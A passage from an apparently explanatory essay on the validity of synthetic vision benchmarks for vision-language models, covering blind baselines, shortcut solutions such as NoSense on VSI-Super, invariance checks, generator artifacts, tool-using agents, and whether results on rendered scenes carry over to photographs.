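Pruning VSI-Bench raises the plain difference for the trained LLaVA-Video-7B from 12.4 to 16.7 points, but it raises the share gained only from about 22% to 25%. Most of the wider difference therefore comes from deleting questions on which the video had little room to help. Those questions are worth removing, but the model doesn't use the video much better on the ones that remain.

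A high blind score is not always a flaw. MMMU is supposed to test college-level knowledge as well as vision, so a medical student might also answer some of its questions from the text alone. Whether this is a problem depends on what the builder claims. Such questions can help show that a model understands medicine, but they contribute nothing to a claim that it can read a scan. Blind success also doesn't show that a model ignores images when it has them, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it does.

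It helps to read the blind answers as well as score them. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) did this and found models that kept giving the same answer, which earned points because that answer was common. If a blind model scores 35% on the apple questions by always replying "3", the builder needs to even out how often each count appears. If its replies vary, the clues are probably in the wording.

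A low score without the image, even after training, rules out only clues in the text. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) searched an older set of questions about photographs for simple rules that predicted the answer from words in the question, objects in the picture, or both. It found about 1.12 million rules, of which only about 50,000 used words alone. Around 90% combined words with objects, and a test that removes the picture can't detect those.

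## Right answers reached from the image by the wrong route

Some shortcuts depend on information in the picture, so a blind test can't detect them. Suppose the tablecloth is slightly brighter in every scene that contains a real apple. A model that uses only the cloth's brightness will score well with the pictures and drop to chance without them, just like a model that uses the apples.

The best-documented case is VSI-Super, a benchmark of long videos that its builders edited and joined together. Simple methods did well on it for reasons that apply equally to still scenes.

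### How VSI-Super works

*Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VSI-Super to test spatial supersensing, its term for building and updating an internal model of the three-dimensional world from a continuous stream of video. The benchmark has two parts, both made from room tours, videos that someone shot while walking through a home.

In the recall part (VSR), annotators used an image-editing model to put an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, into four frames of a tour, in a different spot each time. They then joined this tour to others to make videos lasting from ten minutes to four hours. The model being tested has to choose, from four options, the order in which the bear appeared on the bed, in the bathtub, in the sink and on the floor.

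In the counting part (VSC), the team joined several unedited tours and asked the model for the total number of one kind of object, such as chairs. The camera often passes the same chair more than once within a tour, and the model must count it only once.

The team's own model, also called Cambrian-S, uses a different procedure for each part. Both rely on "surprise", which is how wrong the model's prediction of the next frame was. For recall, the model compresses the unsurprising frames, and when the question arrives it retrieves the stored frames that best match the question. For counting, it treats a very surprising frame as the start of a new room. It then counts the objects seen since the previous such frame and clears its memory. At the end, it adds up the counts.

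On ten-minute videos, Cambrian-S scored 45.0% on recall and 42.0% on counting, which gives partial credit for close counts. Without the special procedures, and with one frame per second, it scored 38.3% on recall and 0.6% on counting, so the counting procedure accounts for nearly all of the counting score.

### NoSense: four frames and no memory of the rest

Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, tried the recall questions with a much simpler method. They call it NoSense, short for "no supersensing". It uses the image-text matching model SigLIP 2 and no language model:

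1. Take one frame per second and rate each frame separately for how well it matches the object's name, such as "teddy bear".
2. Keep the four best matches, in the order in which they appeared.
3. Rate each of these four frames against each of the four places, for example a teddy bear with a bathtub.
4. For each answer option, add up the four ratings that it implies. If the option is "bed, sink, bathtub, floor", this means the first frame's rating for the bed, the second frame's for the sink, and so on. Choose the option with the highest total.

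| Method | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cambrian-S | 45.0% | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| NoSense | 98.3% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| NoSense, matching frames to the whole question | 90.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |

NoSense also scored about 95% on videos of two and four hours. It doesn't represent the rooms or track anything from one frame to the next. A system can answer these questions just by finding four odd frames and naming what is next to the bear.

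Yang and colleagues had looked for shortcuts by testing a model with only the question, with a single frame, and with written captions of 32 frames. A single frame can't show four places. The captions could have worked, but a ten-minute video has 600 frames at one per second, so 32 captions cover about 5% of them. If the bear is visible in only one of those 600 frames at each place, the captions will almost always miss at least one place. These checks were sensible for ordinary video benchmarks, but none resembled the easiest way to pass this one.

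The result is stronger evidence about the questions than about Cambrian-S. Udandarao and colleagues think Cambrian-S plausibly benefits from the same kind of frame search, because it also retrieves stored frames by their similarity to the question. But a model that made full use of this search would score far above 45%.

The builder of a still-image benchmark can copy the method by writing the simplest program that might pass. If a counting benchmark shows only red apples of equal size that never overlap, the program can divide the number of red pixels by the area of one apple. Fu and colleagues store several measurements with each of their counting pictures, including the total area of the objects, the area of the outline around them and their average spacing. A builder can use such a record to check how well each measurement predicts the right answer, and whether a model's errors follow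 the area when a larger area doesn't mean more objects.

### Showing the same video again

For the counting part, Udandarao and colleagues used an invariance check, which changes the input without changing the right answer and tests whether the model's answer changes. Their check, VSC-Repeat, replays each ten-minute video up to five more times. No new chairs appear, so the right count stays the same.

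Cambrian-S's score fell from 42.0% to 3.6% when the video played three times, and to 0% when it played six times. The model did much better on ordinary VSC videos that were just as long, so length alone did not cause the drop.

The fall to 0% looks dramatic partly because any count that is wrong by half or more scores zero, so a model only has to count everything twice to get 0%. The predicted counts are better evidence, and they rose roughly in proportion to the number of showings. For example, a model that found 18 chairs in one showing would report about 54 after three. We would expect this from the counting procedure, because the jump back to the first room is surprising, so the model starts a new segment and counts the same chairs again.

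This flaw doesn't lower scores on the original videos, because no tour appears twice. Yang and colleagues list repeat sightings among the difficulties of the task, but a chair can reappear only within its own tour, so Cambrian-S never had to recognise a room it had already left for another.

A builder can run much the same check with still pictures. The builder gives the model two views of the apple table, taken from opposite sides, and tells it that both show the same table. There are still three real apples, so a reply of 6 would mean that the model counted each picture separately and added the results.

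### The reply from the Cambrian-S team

Udandarao and colleagues sent their findings to the Cambrian-S team before publication and printed the reply, dated 20 November 2025, in their appendix. The team accepted the experiments as sound but disagreed about what the recall result means.

They compared VSR to needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a language model has to find a random string hidden in a long document. A search tool can find the string immediately, but nobody concludes that the tool understands long documents or that the test is useless for language models. They also said they had assumed the model wouldn't know the question while watching the video, and admitted that they hadn't explained this clearly. NoSense doesn't meet that assumption because it needs the object's name to decide which frames to keep.

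The comparison with the search tool is fair, but it supports a smaller claim than the original one. A needle test shows that a model can find a detail in a long text, and by the same reasoning, VSR shows that a model can find four odd frames in a long video. That ability is useful for a model with limited memory, but it falls far short of an internal model of a three-dimensional world.

Hiding the question until the end would not change this much, because a program could store SigLIP's description of every frame and search the descriptions once the question arrives. A four-hour video sampled at one frame per second has 14,400 frames. With roughly 1,000 numbers per frame and two bytes per number, the descriptions take up about 30 megabytes. Hiding the question would exclude this method only if the benchmark also limited memory very tightly.

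On the repeated videos, the team agreed that Cambrian-S has this limitation. They had left out repeated scenes on purpose because including them makes a strong, general solution much harder to find, and they said the next version should probably include them. Starting with an easier version is reasonable, but the team's counting method only works if rooms never return, so readers needed to know that the test videos guaranteed this. The 42.0% is evidence about counting in a series of new rooms, not about keeping track of which objects the model has already seen.

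The benchmark stayed in use after the exchange. *Spatial-TTT*, a paper from March 2026 about a model for streaming video, reports results on both parts as evidence of long-horizon spatial sensing. Its recall scores range from 28.3% to 38.3%, well below what NoSense scores without any spatial sensing.

### A successor made from unedited video

Gu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild*, built a new version called VSI-SUPER-WILD, with no inserted objects and no joined clips. It has 6,980 questions about 442 videos, which last 39 minutes on average and over four hours at most. The videos come from 360-degree recordings of places such as shops, streets and stations. There are four tasks:

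- Say in which direction the camera was moving at a given moment, relative to where it was pointing.
- Put four places in the order in which the camera passed them.
- Put objects in the order of their first or last appearance.
- Count the different objects of one kind.

The second task directly guards against frame matching by using pictures of each place that face a different direction from the view in the video. The 360-degree recordings make this possible without image generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 44.36, and GPT-5.4 scored 34.52. Gemini got 63.84% on the order of places, while most of the other models were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

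Gu and colleagues also compared rotated and unrotated pictures and concluded that models fail to recognise a place from a new angle. Their examples don't show this. GPT-5.4 fell from 26.0% to 24.9% and Cambrian-S-7B from 26.2% to 25.6%, but both were already guessing on the unrotated pictures. An invariance check is informative only for a model that succeeds on the original items, so the comparison would be more informative for Gemini.

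Low scores on the benchmark can also result simply from sparse frame sampling. Most of the models received 128 evenly spaced frames per video, which is one frame every 18 seconds for a video of average length and one every two minutes for the longest. An object visible for five seconds may not appear in any of those frames.

The margins of error are probably too small as well. Each 360-degree recording supplies up to four of the 442 videos, one for each direction, so many questions share the same walk. But the reported standard error for Cambrian-S-7B, 0.54 points, is about what 6,980 independent questions would give.

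Even in unedited video, with no inserted teddy bears, a simple program could search frame by frame for each object's first appearance, much as NoSense does. Cambrian-S-7B correctly answered 50.7% of the questions about first appearances and 30.0% of those about last appearances. It would be worth testing a frame search on both kinds of question before attributing this gap to a failure to update a memory.

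### Traces of how the pictures were made

The edited frames in VSR were easy to find because the objects were out of place. Editing can also leave traces unrelated to the content, which is a risk for VisMin's counting pairs. A blurred patch or an overly sharp outline can help a model guess the answer if it occurs more often with one answer than with another.

Datasets of unanswerable questions are especially prone to this problem. They test whether a model declines to answer when the picture lacks the necessary information, and their builders often make the unanswerable items by altering answerable ones. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) audited three such datasets and a new one of their own. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the picture or only the question, then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether the item was answerable. Neither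 input alone should be enough, since the same picture can answer one question and not another.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy averaged over the two classes, so guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset | How the builders made unanswerable items | Picture alone | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUBench, tables | Blanked out cells | 99.67% | 50.00% |
| MM-UPD, mismatched pictures | Paired the question with a picture from another source | 74.71% | 50.01% |
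| MM-UPD, missing options | Removed the right option | 50.00% | 99.85% |
| UNK-VQA, masked objects | Masked an object in the picture | 46.45% | 49.42% |
| VAD-R (their own) | Wrote questions that an unedited photograph can't answer | 47.56% | 48.22% |

For the tables in TUBench, the classifier rated every unanswerable item as more likely to be unanswerable than any answerable one. Its few errors came from the threshold it used to separate the two groups. A blank cell is a legitimate reason not to answer, but only if the question needs that cell. Since blank cells appeared only in the unanswerable items, a model never had to check whether the question needed them. The builders could have prevented this by also blanking an irrelevant cell in each answerable table.

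Masking objects in UNK-VQA left little trace, so editing doesn't always reveal the answer. But that part of the audit used only 207 pictures, and a second measure, based on how well the classifier ranked them, suggested a weak signal.

Plain accuracy would have been a misleading sign of a leak here. The classifier got 61.46% of the masked-object items right from the question alone, but a program that always predicts "unanswerable" does equally well, because that same share of the items is unanswerable.

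The low figures for VAD-R should also be read with caution. He and Chen had used a similar classifier, based on the same Qwen model, to remove questions whose wording gave away the answer. As with SugarCrepe, a set filtered with one program may still contain cues that another can detect. The result for pictures is better evidence because they didn't filter on pictures, but this classifier had only 300 items to learn from and might have missed a weak cue.

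An apple benchmark could have the same problem as the TUBench tables. Suppose the builder makes the "no" pictures, which contain no real apple, by using an image model to paint a wax apple over the real one. Only the "no" pictures then have a repainted patch. The builder can paint a new real apple over the old one in the "yes" pictures so that both kinds have a patch. Rendering every picture from scratch is cleaner, as long as they all use the same renderer version and image compression.

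The test by He and Chen needs one change before it can check for such traces. If the question is always "Is there a real apple on this table?", a classifier that predicts the answer from the picture may have learned to recognise real apples. The builder should cover every apple-shaped object with a grey square before training the classifier. If the classifier still beats chance, it must be using something else, such as the lighting or the positions of the squares.

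### When a model can run code

Many models can now write and run a program while answering a question. For a flat drawing of red circles and blue squares, a short program can get the right number of circles without recognising a circle, by selecting all pixels above a certain level of red and counting the separate regions. In the apple scene, the same program would return 9, because the real apples, wax apples and balls are all red. If two of them touched in the picture, it would return fewer.

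Developers deliberately teach models this technique. *OpenVisTool* (2026) is a recipe for training models to use image tools. Its instructions recommend a colour mask for targets such as "the red car". The tool returns a box around each matching region, and the model counts or checks the boxed regions.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares results with and without code. Its benchmark, ActiveVision, has 17 tasks that require repeated looking, such as following a tangled rope or counting the separate fields in an aerial picture. A program draws the exact shapes and computes the answer. GPT-Image-2 then redraws the picture to look like a photograph, with instructions to keep all positions and counts. The redrawing could introduce errors, but three people gave the computed answer 96.1% of the time on average, so few of the pictures can be wrong.

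| Tested on 85 items | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, the best model without tools | 10.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 without tools | 3.5% |
| Three coding agents | 24.7–50.6% |
| People | 96.1% |

The coding agents, which wrote and ran their own image-processing programs, did best on tasks where such code is reliable. On the realistic pictures, they often failed to notice when their code had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues chose realistic pictures partly because simple image processing tends to fail on them. The agents might have scored much higher on the original flat drawings without being any better at seeing.

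Whether using code counts as cheating depends on what the builder claims. If a grocer wants to know how many apples are on a shelf, a system that reliably counts them with code is competent at the job. But if the claim is that a model can see and count, the code has replaced the ability being tested. A colour threshold that only works on flat drawings is a shortcut even for the grocer, because it will fail when there are shadows on the shelf.

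Some benchmarks are meant to test the use of code, so guessing by eye would be the shortcut. *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026) asks for quantities that people can't judge precisely by eye, such as how far a photograph has been rotated. The accepted error is typically two pixels in an image 512 pixels wide, and the generator discards any item that a good guess by eye would get right.

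*Give the Model a Finger* (2026) lets the model count with tools that do only part of the task. The model can place a numbered dot at any position it names, or enlarge part of the picture. The tools never detect or recognise anything, so the model still has to find the objects. But they number the dots automatically, so the model can't lose its place in the sequence of numbers.

For the apple benchmark, it makes sense to report a score without tools, one with dots and enlargement, and one with code. The files need checking before the test with code, because an agent that can open the image file may also read its name and any metadata about how it was made. A file called "3real_2wax.png" gives away the answer, and so does a scene specification in the same folder. Using either is cheating by any definition, though the builder is mostly to blame.

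### Learning the habits of the generator

Rendering new test pictures prevents a model from relying on memorized answers. But if the generator is public, a developer can also use it to make training pictures, and the model can learn patterns specific to the generator, such as a maximum of five real apples on the table or the same gloss on every wax apple.

The VSI-Bench items were new to Cambrian-S, but route planning was the only new kind of item. Yang and colleagues made 590,667 training questions, mostly from templates, which covered every other type of question in the benchmark. Some were about rooms from the same collections that VSI-Bench uses, though none used the benchmark's own videos.

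| Type of question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 18.1% | 73.5% |
| Room size | 22.2% | 70.1% |
| Order of appearance | 33.0% | 76.6% |
| Route planning (not in the training data) | 24.6% | 36.6% |

The team sees the gain on route planning as a sign of generalisation, and it may be one. But it is much smaller than the other gains in the table, which suggests that a good part of those came from practice with particular question types, including the textual regularities discussed in the previous section. Route planning may also be harder to improve, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the other gains came from practice.

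Benchmark builders have long tried to detect shortcuts by leaving some combinations of attributes out of the training images. CLEVR has a version for this purpose, the Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT). Its training images show cubes only in grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders only in red, green, purple or cyan. One of the test sets swaps the two groups of colours. A model that has learned to use colour to identify shape will make mistakes on red cubes, while one that recognises shape and colour separately should not. Johnson and colleagues found that the models of the time did worse on the swapped set.

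*Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, a study from May 2026, shows that held-out combinations may not be enough. The team trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to search for a coloured letter among 50. One version answered directly, and the other first listed each object's position, shape and colour. The training targets were six combinations, such as a green T and a grey F, and the test targets were ten others, such as a grey T.

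With one target in the picture, both versions were nearly perfect, even on the new combinations. The team then included test pictures with 2, 10 or even 50 targets, though training pictures had never contained more than one. Extra targets should make the task easier, since a picture with 50 targets contains nothing else. The version that listed the objects still did well, but the direct version did not, evidently because it had learned something that worked only for a single target among many other objects.

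The held-out combinations in this study were also not entirely new to the model. In one published example, the target is a grey F and the distractors include a grey T, which is one of the held-out targets. The model had therefore seen grey Ts, but only as distractors. A stricter test would keep the held-out combinations out of the training pictures altogether.

In the same study, models trained to count up to 10 objects were tested on 11 to 15. The direct version's score dropped to 0% on the larger numbers, and the team concludes that it had not learned to count. A narrower explanation is that it had learned never to answer above 10, because no training answer exceeded 10. A model could judge the numbers from 6 to 10 quite well and still be limited in this way. Under either explanation, its score within the training range would have been misleading.

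### Private generators and changed settings

A builder can keep the generator private so that nobody can train on its output. But then outsiders can't inspect it for mistakes, and the earlier sections describe many that outsiders found. A developer could also still write a similar program after reading the paper. A compromise is to publish the code with one set of 3D models and materials and keep a second set private for testing.

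Changing the settings between the public and private versions of a benchmark exposes more shortcuts than keeping the settings secret. In the apple benchmark, the public version might have up to five real apples, a camera at head height and wax apples that are always red. The private version could have up to eight real apples, a lower camera and some green wax apples. Changing one setting at a time is best, because a drop in score after three changes doesn't show which shortcut the model had learned.

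Such changes also expose assumptions that engineers have built into a system. NoSense keeps exactly four frames because every recall question involves four places. If the generator inserted the bear three times in some videos and six times in others, NoSense's designers would have to write a different program. That program might still work, so the change would reveal the dependence on the number four but would not make the task require any more spatial reasoning.

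### Invariance checks for the apple scene

Udandarao and colleagues recommend building invariance checks into the benchmark and reporting the results with the main score. For long videos, they suggest repeating scenes, returning to a room after a long delay, and changing the playback speed. A renderer makes such checks easy for the usual apple scene, where the right answer to "How many real apples are there?" stays 3 in every version.

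| Change | What an altered answer may reveal |
|---|---|
| Another tablecloth and room | The model relied on the background |
| Mirrored layout | The model relied on where real apples usually are |
| Blue balls instead of red | The model counted by colour |
| Another renderer | The model relied on how one program draws wax or fruit |

The table lists only likely explanations. A new cloth may also make the seams harder to see, and a second renderer may draw the wax less convincingly, so people should check that they can still answer the questions.

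Each change also has its own complications. Mirroring the image doesn't affect counts, but it swaps the answers to questions about left and right and reverses any writing. Making the balls blue makes the scene easier, because they no longer share the apples' colour. If a model's answer then changes from 9 to 5, it had been counting the balls and is still counting the wax apples. A change from 9 to 3 is harder to interpret, because the model now gives the right answer but may only have needed a less confusing scene.

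Comparing average scores can hide the effect of mirroring. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 original pictures and on 80 of the mirrored ones. If it failed on the same 20 scenes both times, mirroring made no difference. If its errors on the two versions are unrelated, it will be right on both versions of only about 64 scenes, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The builder should therefore count how many individual answers change. Some models also give different answers when they see the same picture twice, so the builder needs to measure how often that happens first and subtract it from the count.

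A model that always answers "3" passes all four checks, so each check should be paired with one in which the picture barely changes but the answer does. For example, replacing one real apple with a wax one changes the right answer to 2. A model that counts real apples should answer 2 after that swap and still answer 3 when only the tablecloth changes.

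## Whether results on made scenes hold for photographs

A synthetic benchmark can pass every check described so far and still predict poorly how models handle photographs. Those checks test whether a model's answers about made scenes come from the right ability. Most builders also want their results to hold for photographs, because few people need a model that works only on rendered scenes.

### Three different claims

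Suppose one model scores 40% on the apple benchmark and another scores 95%. The builder might conclude that the first would also miscount apples in photographs, that the second would count them well, or just that the second would count them better than the first. These conclusions need different evidence, and any of them can be true when the others are false.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could make it false |
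|---|---|---|
| Failures carry over | Models that fail on made scenes also fail on similar photographs that people can answer | Photographs contain helpful cues that the made scenes lack |
| Successes carry over | Models that pass on made scenes also pass on photographs as varied as those they will meet in use | Photographs add clutter, shadows and odd angles |
| Rankings carry over | Several models, including some of similar ability, keep their order | Only the large differences between models persist |

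We can expect failures to carry over to photographs more reliably than successes only if the made scene is easier in every respect. A made scene is usually a simplified photograph, so a model that can't count five circles on a white background seems unlikely to count five birds in a tree. But a picture with no background can also be harder to interpret.

The best evidence comes from testing the same models on the same task with both synthetic scenes and photographs. Few studies do this, and in those that do, the two sets of images tend to differ in more than realism.

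### Counting objects behind a black box

*CAPTURE*, by Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, tests whether models can count objects they can't fully see. The objects form a regular pattern, such as four rows of four cups, and a black box covers some of them. The model has to give the total, assuming the pattern continues behind the box. One part of the benchmark has 924 photographs from FSC-147, a collection made for counting research, with the boxes added by hand. The other has 1,250 drawings of dots or squares.

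The error on each picture is the difference between the model's answer and the right one, divided by their sum. GPT-4o counted 21 cups in a picture of 16, for example, which is an error of 5 / 37, or 13.5%. The table shows average errors, so lower is better.

| | Photographs | Photographs with a box | Drawings | Drawings with a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Kimi-VL | 23.5% | 26.0% | 16.9% | 18.1% |
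| Qwen2-VL | 19.0% | 29.3% | 6.6% | 11.7% |
| MiniCPM-o | 23.8% | 30.1% | 17.1% | 19.0% |
| Molmo | 25.9% | 32.5% | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| InternVL2 | 26.2% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| People | – | 3.8% | – | 0.9% |

All six models did worse with the box on both photographs and drawings, so the finding that hidden objects cause errors carried over to photographs. But the size of the effect did not carry over. For Qwen2-VL it was twice as large on photographs as on drawings, and for Molmo the reverse was true.

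The models' errors were also much larger on photographs, but this is weak evidence that realism caused the difference. The photographs contain 61 objects on average and the drawings 10. The boxes hide about 14 objects in the photographs and fewer than three in the drawings. People made larger errors on the photographs too. Pothiraj and colleagues also chose each model's best prompt out of ten separately for photographs and drawings, so the prompt wording may differ too.

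The two halves may not measure the same ability. CountGD, a specialised program that counts only visible objects, had an error of 10.3% on 149 of the photographs, lower than the VLMs' errors. A model can therefore do well on the photographs by counting carefully and ignoring the box. On the drawings, a perfect count of the visible objects would give an error of roughly 2.7 / 17.3, or 16%, and GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL both had lower errors than that.

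### Photographs, cartoons and AI-generated pictures

In *ORBIT* (2025), Kolari, Khojasteh and colleagues asked 1,080 counting questions about 360 pictures. A third of the pictures are photographs, a third are "animated" (cartoons and other digital drawings), and GPT-4o and Grok 3 generated the rest. All three sets cover the same 26 themes, such as kitchens and zoos. The questions require some knowledge about the objects, such as which ones are mammals or need electricity.

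| | Photographs | Animated | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 22.9% | 33.1% | 28.5% |
| Average of two people | 61.7% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Models' score as a share of people's | 37% | 40% | 37% |

Kolari and colleagues suggest that photographs were harder for the models because they are more cluttered. But people also found them harder, by about the same proportion (last row, calculated from the other two). The team acknowledges that the questions about photographs may simply have been harder or more ambiguous. The human scores are imprecise, since each person answered only 30 questions per type, but they provide no evidence that photographs are a particular problem for models.

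The generated pictures in ORBIT also came without known answers, so annotators wrote the answers after looking at the pictures. A second annotator initially agreed with only 70% of them. They disagreed, for example, about whether a window and its pane are separate glass objects and whether a knife with a plastic handle is made of metal. ORBIT therefore compares kinds of picture, but not methods of building synthetic benchmarks.

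### A counting test with two sets of photographs

Hou, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models*, used photographs and rendered scenes with more similar numbers of objects. They took photographs with up to 40 objects from FSC-147 and rendered their own scenes, SolidCount, with 8 to 40 coloured solids that hardly overlap. They tested four VLMs and three programs built for counting.

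| Model | Exact counts on FSC-147 photographs | Exact counts on rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 80% |
| T2ICount (counting program) | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 23% | 30% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 21% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 20% | 21% |
| TFOC (counting program) | 14% | 3% |
| PseCo (counting program) | 1% | 6% |

T2ICount did badly on the rendered scenes but came second on the photographs. Its counts on the rendered scenes were wrong by 68 objects on average, although no scene had more than 40. Half of these scenes have a checkerboard background, which the programs often counted as objects. The checkerboard explains only part of the failure, because T2ICount's average error was still 33 objects when the background was plain grey fabric.

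Claude and GPT-5 did about equally well on the photographs but were 40 points apart on the rendered scenes. The prompt may account for some of this gap. The table shows each VLM's results with its best prompt. The most elaborate prompt required the model to mark and label every object before giving a total. That prompt helped Claude a great deal on the rendered scenes but made no significant difference on the photographs. A builder who tested it only on rendered scenes would have overestimated its value.

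Photographs for counting research often show many copies of one thing, such as bottle caps, while rendered scenes can mix shapes. Gemini counted 70.4% of the rendered scenes correctly when the solids had mixed shapes and 52.7% when they all had the same shape. Rendered scenes with mixed shapes may therefore be easier for VLMs than these photographs for a reason unrelated to realism.

Hou and colleagues used a second set of photographs, FSCD-LVIS, on which no model got more than 4% of the counts right. They blame much of this on the annotations, which include objects cut off at the edge of the picture and categories such as "log" that are hard to count. Gemini's scores on the two sets of photographs (51% on FSC-147 and 4% on FSCD-LVIS) differ more than its scores on FSC-147 and the rendered scenes, so researchers who claim that a result holds for photographs need to specify which photographs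 they mean.

### Rankings that agree only from a distance

Even if the scores on made scenes are too high or too low, the order of the models might still be right. The usual measure of this is Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. These invented scores show how a high value can mislead.

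| Model | Made scenes | Photographs | Rank on made scenes | Rank on photographs | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 81% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 93% | 78% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 91% | 82% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 90% | 80% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 75% | 62% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 60% | 51% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| G | 45% | 40% | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| H | 30% | 27% | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10. The correlation is 1 − 60 / 504 = 0.88 for all eight models, but 1 − 60 / 60 = 0 for the top four alone. The overall value is high because of differences in general ability. Models E to H are worse at nearly everything and would probably come last on an unrelated test too. Someone choosing a model to use would be choosing among A, B, C and D, and the ranking on made scenes does not help predict how those four rank on photographs.

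In ORBIT, the rank correlation between models' scores on photographs and on AI-generated pictures is about 0.96 across all 12 models, but only about 0.1 among the four that did best on photographs. In CAPTURE, when a black box covers part of the image, the correlation between photographs and drawings is about 0.3 across the six models, and Kimi-VL ranks second on photographs but fifth on drawings. In the study by Hou and colleagues, the correlation is about 0.5 across all seven systems and 0.8 among the four vision-language models.

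A low correlation among the top models can arise by chance, even if made scenes and photographs require the same abilities. In ORBIT, the top four models each answered 360 questions about photographs and scored between 28.9% and 32.2%. The margin of error on each score is nearly 5 points, so their order could easily be due to chance. One way to check is to split the photographs into two random halves and rank the models on each half. If the two rankings differ from each other as much as they differ from the ranking on made scenes, the benchmark needs more pictures before anyone can say whether the ranking carries over.

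### How a background can help or hurt

Auto-Comp shows why no single correction can convert scores on made scenes into scores on photographs. Sbrolli and colleagues conclude that a realistic background helps models judge positions but makes it harder for them to match colours to objects. In the largest improvement they report, a SigLIP 2 model's score for judging the order of three objects rose from 24.6% with a white background to 42.0% with a realistic one. They blame the lower colour scores on the other colours in a realistic scene.

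This finding has exceptions. InternVL3-14B did better with realistic backgrounds when the wrong captions only swapped the three objects, but when the captions could also repeat an object, its score fell from 35.9% to 24.1%. The effect on colours also depends on which pictures are compared.

| Score on swapped colours, two objects | White background | Realistic background |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all accepted pictures | 70.4% | 75.0% |
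| CLIP, only scenes accepted in both versions | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| SigLIP 2, all accepted pictures | 74.0% | 75.1% |
| SigLIP 2, only scenes accepted in both versions | 72.1% | 69.0% |

A realistic background seems to help when all accepted pictures are compared, but seems to hurt when only scenes that passed the filter in both versions are included. The filter rejected different scenes in each version, so the two full sets differ in more than the background. Comparisons between made scenes and unrelated photographs have the same weakness, and could even show an effect in the wrong direction.

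Both versions in Auto-Comp come from an image generator, so the results are about realistic backgrounds rather than photographs. They do show that a failure on plain scenes may not carry over to realistic ones. A model that can't tell which of two objects is on top when the background is pure white may be able to when the picture includes a table.

### What failures on simple drawings show

A well-known dispute about whether failures on made scenes carry over to photographs began with *Vision language models are blind* (2024), by Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues. The paper tested four leading models of the time on seven simple tasks with drawn shapes and letters, such as saying whether two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed, or how many circles there were in a logo like the Olympic rings. The models averaged under 60%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered about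 three quarters of the questions correctly.

The models that failed on these drawings were scoring high on broad benchmarks of charts, documents and college-level problems, which shows that such scores don't guarantee precise vision. This is the best reply to the objection that the test is irrelevant. The finding is useful even though people rarely ask a chat assistant whether two circles overlap, and even though a model that can describe a street scene is not blind in any ordinary sense.

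Another objection is that the prompts and settings held the models back. The appendix to *Vision language models are blind* reports that some chat websites gave worse results than direct access to the same company's models, perhaps because of hidden instructions or extra training. The team therefore used direct access for all four models. This was a fair choice, but the difference in results shows that a score depends on the setup as well as the model. Different prompt wording might still have helped.

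The title of *Vision language models are blind* was the weakest part of its argument. A later version has the subtitle "Failing to translate detailed visual features into words", which is a narrower claim because it allows that the details reach the model but get lost before the answer. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) investigated the related question of which parts of a VLM cause failures on basic visual tasks.

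The 2024 scores no longer describe the best models. GPT-5.5 is nearly perfect at the letter search described earlier, but it still fails most of the ActiveVision tasks. So some of the difficulty with fine detail remains, though not necessarily on the same tasks.

The drawings support a fairly limited prediction about photographs. A model that can't tell whether two thin lines touch will probably struggle to tell whether two wires touch in a photograph, but that failure gives much less reason to expect it to confuse a dog with a cat.

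In *Chronological Blindness*, Goswami and Deep (2026) are unusually clear about the limits of their drawings. Their benchmark, CHRONOSIGHT, tests whether models can judge how things change over time, such as how far a fruit has ripened. A program draws every picture from simple shapes and colours. The fruit is an ellipse that turns from green to yellow to brown, and an ageing face is an ellipse that gains wrinkle lines. People averaged 0.89 on the five tasks, and the best of eight open models averaged 0.40.

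Goswami and Deep point out that the benchmark measures whether models recognise these drawn signals. They think a model that does well on it may fail on photographs, and that a model that does badly on it may equally do well on photographs. The second case could happen if a model has seen thousands of photographs of ripening bananas but no ellipses that turn brown.

Some of the low scores may come from trouble with the answer format rather than with vision. InternVL2-8B and CogVLM2-19B have identical scores on all five tasks, which would be a strange coincidence if their answers depended on the pictures. Goswami and Deep attribute part of the gap to models that couldn't produce an answer in the required format. Such a model might do just as badly on photographs, but only if it had to answer in the same format.

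### What training on made scenes can and cannot show

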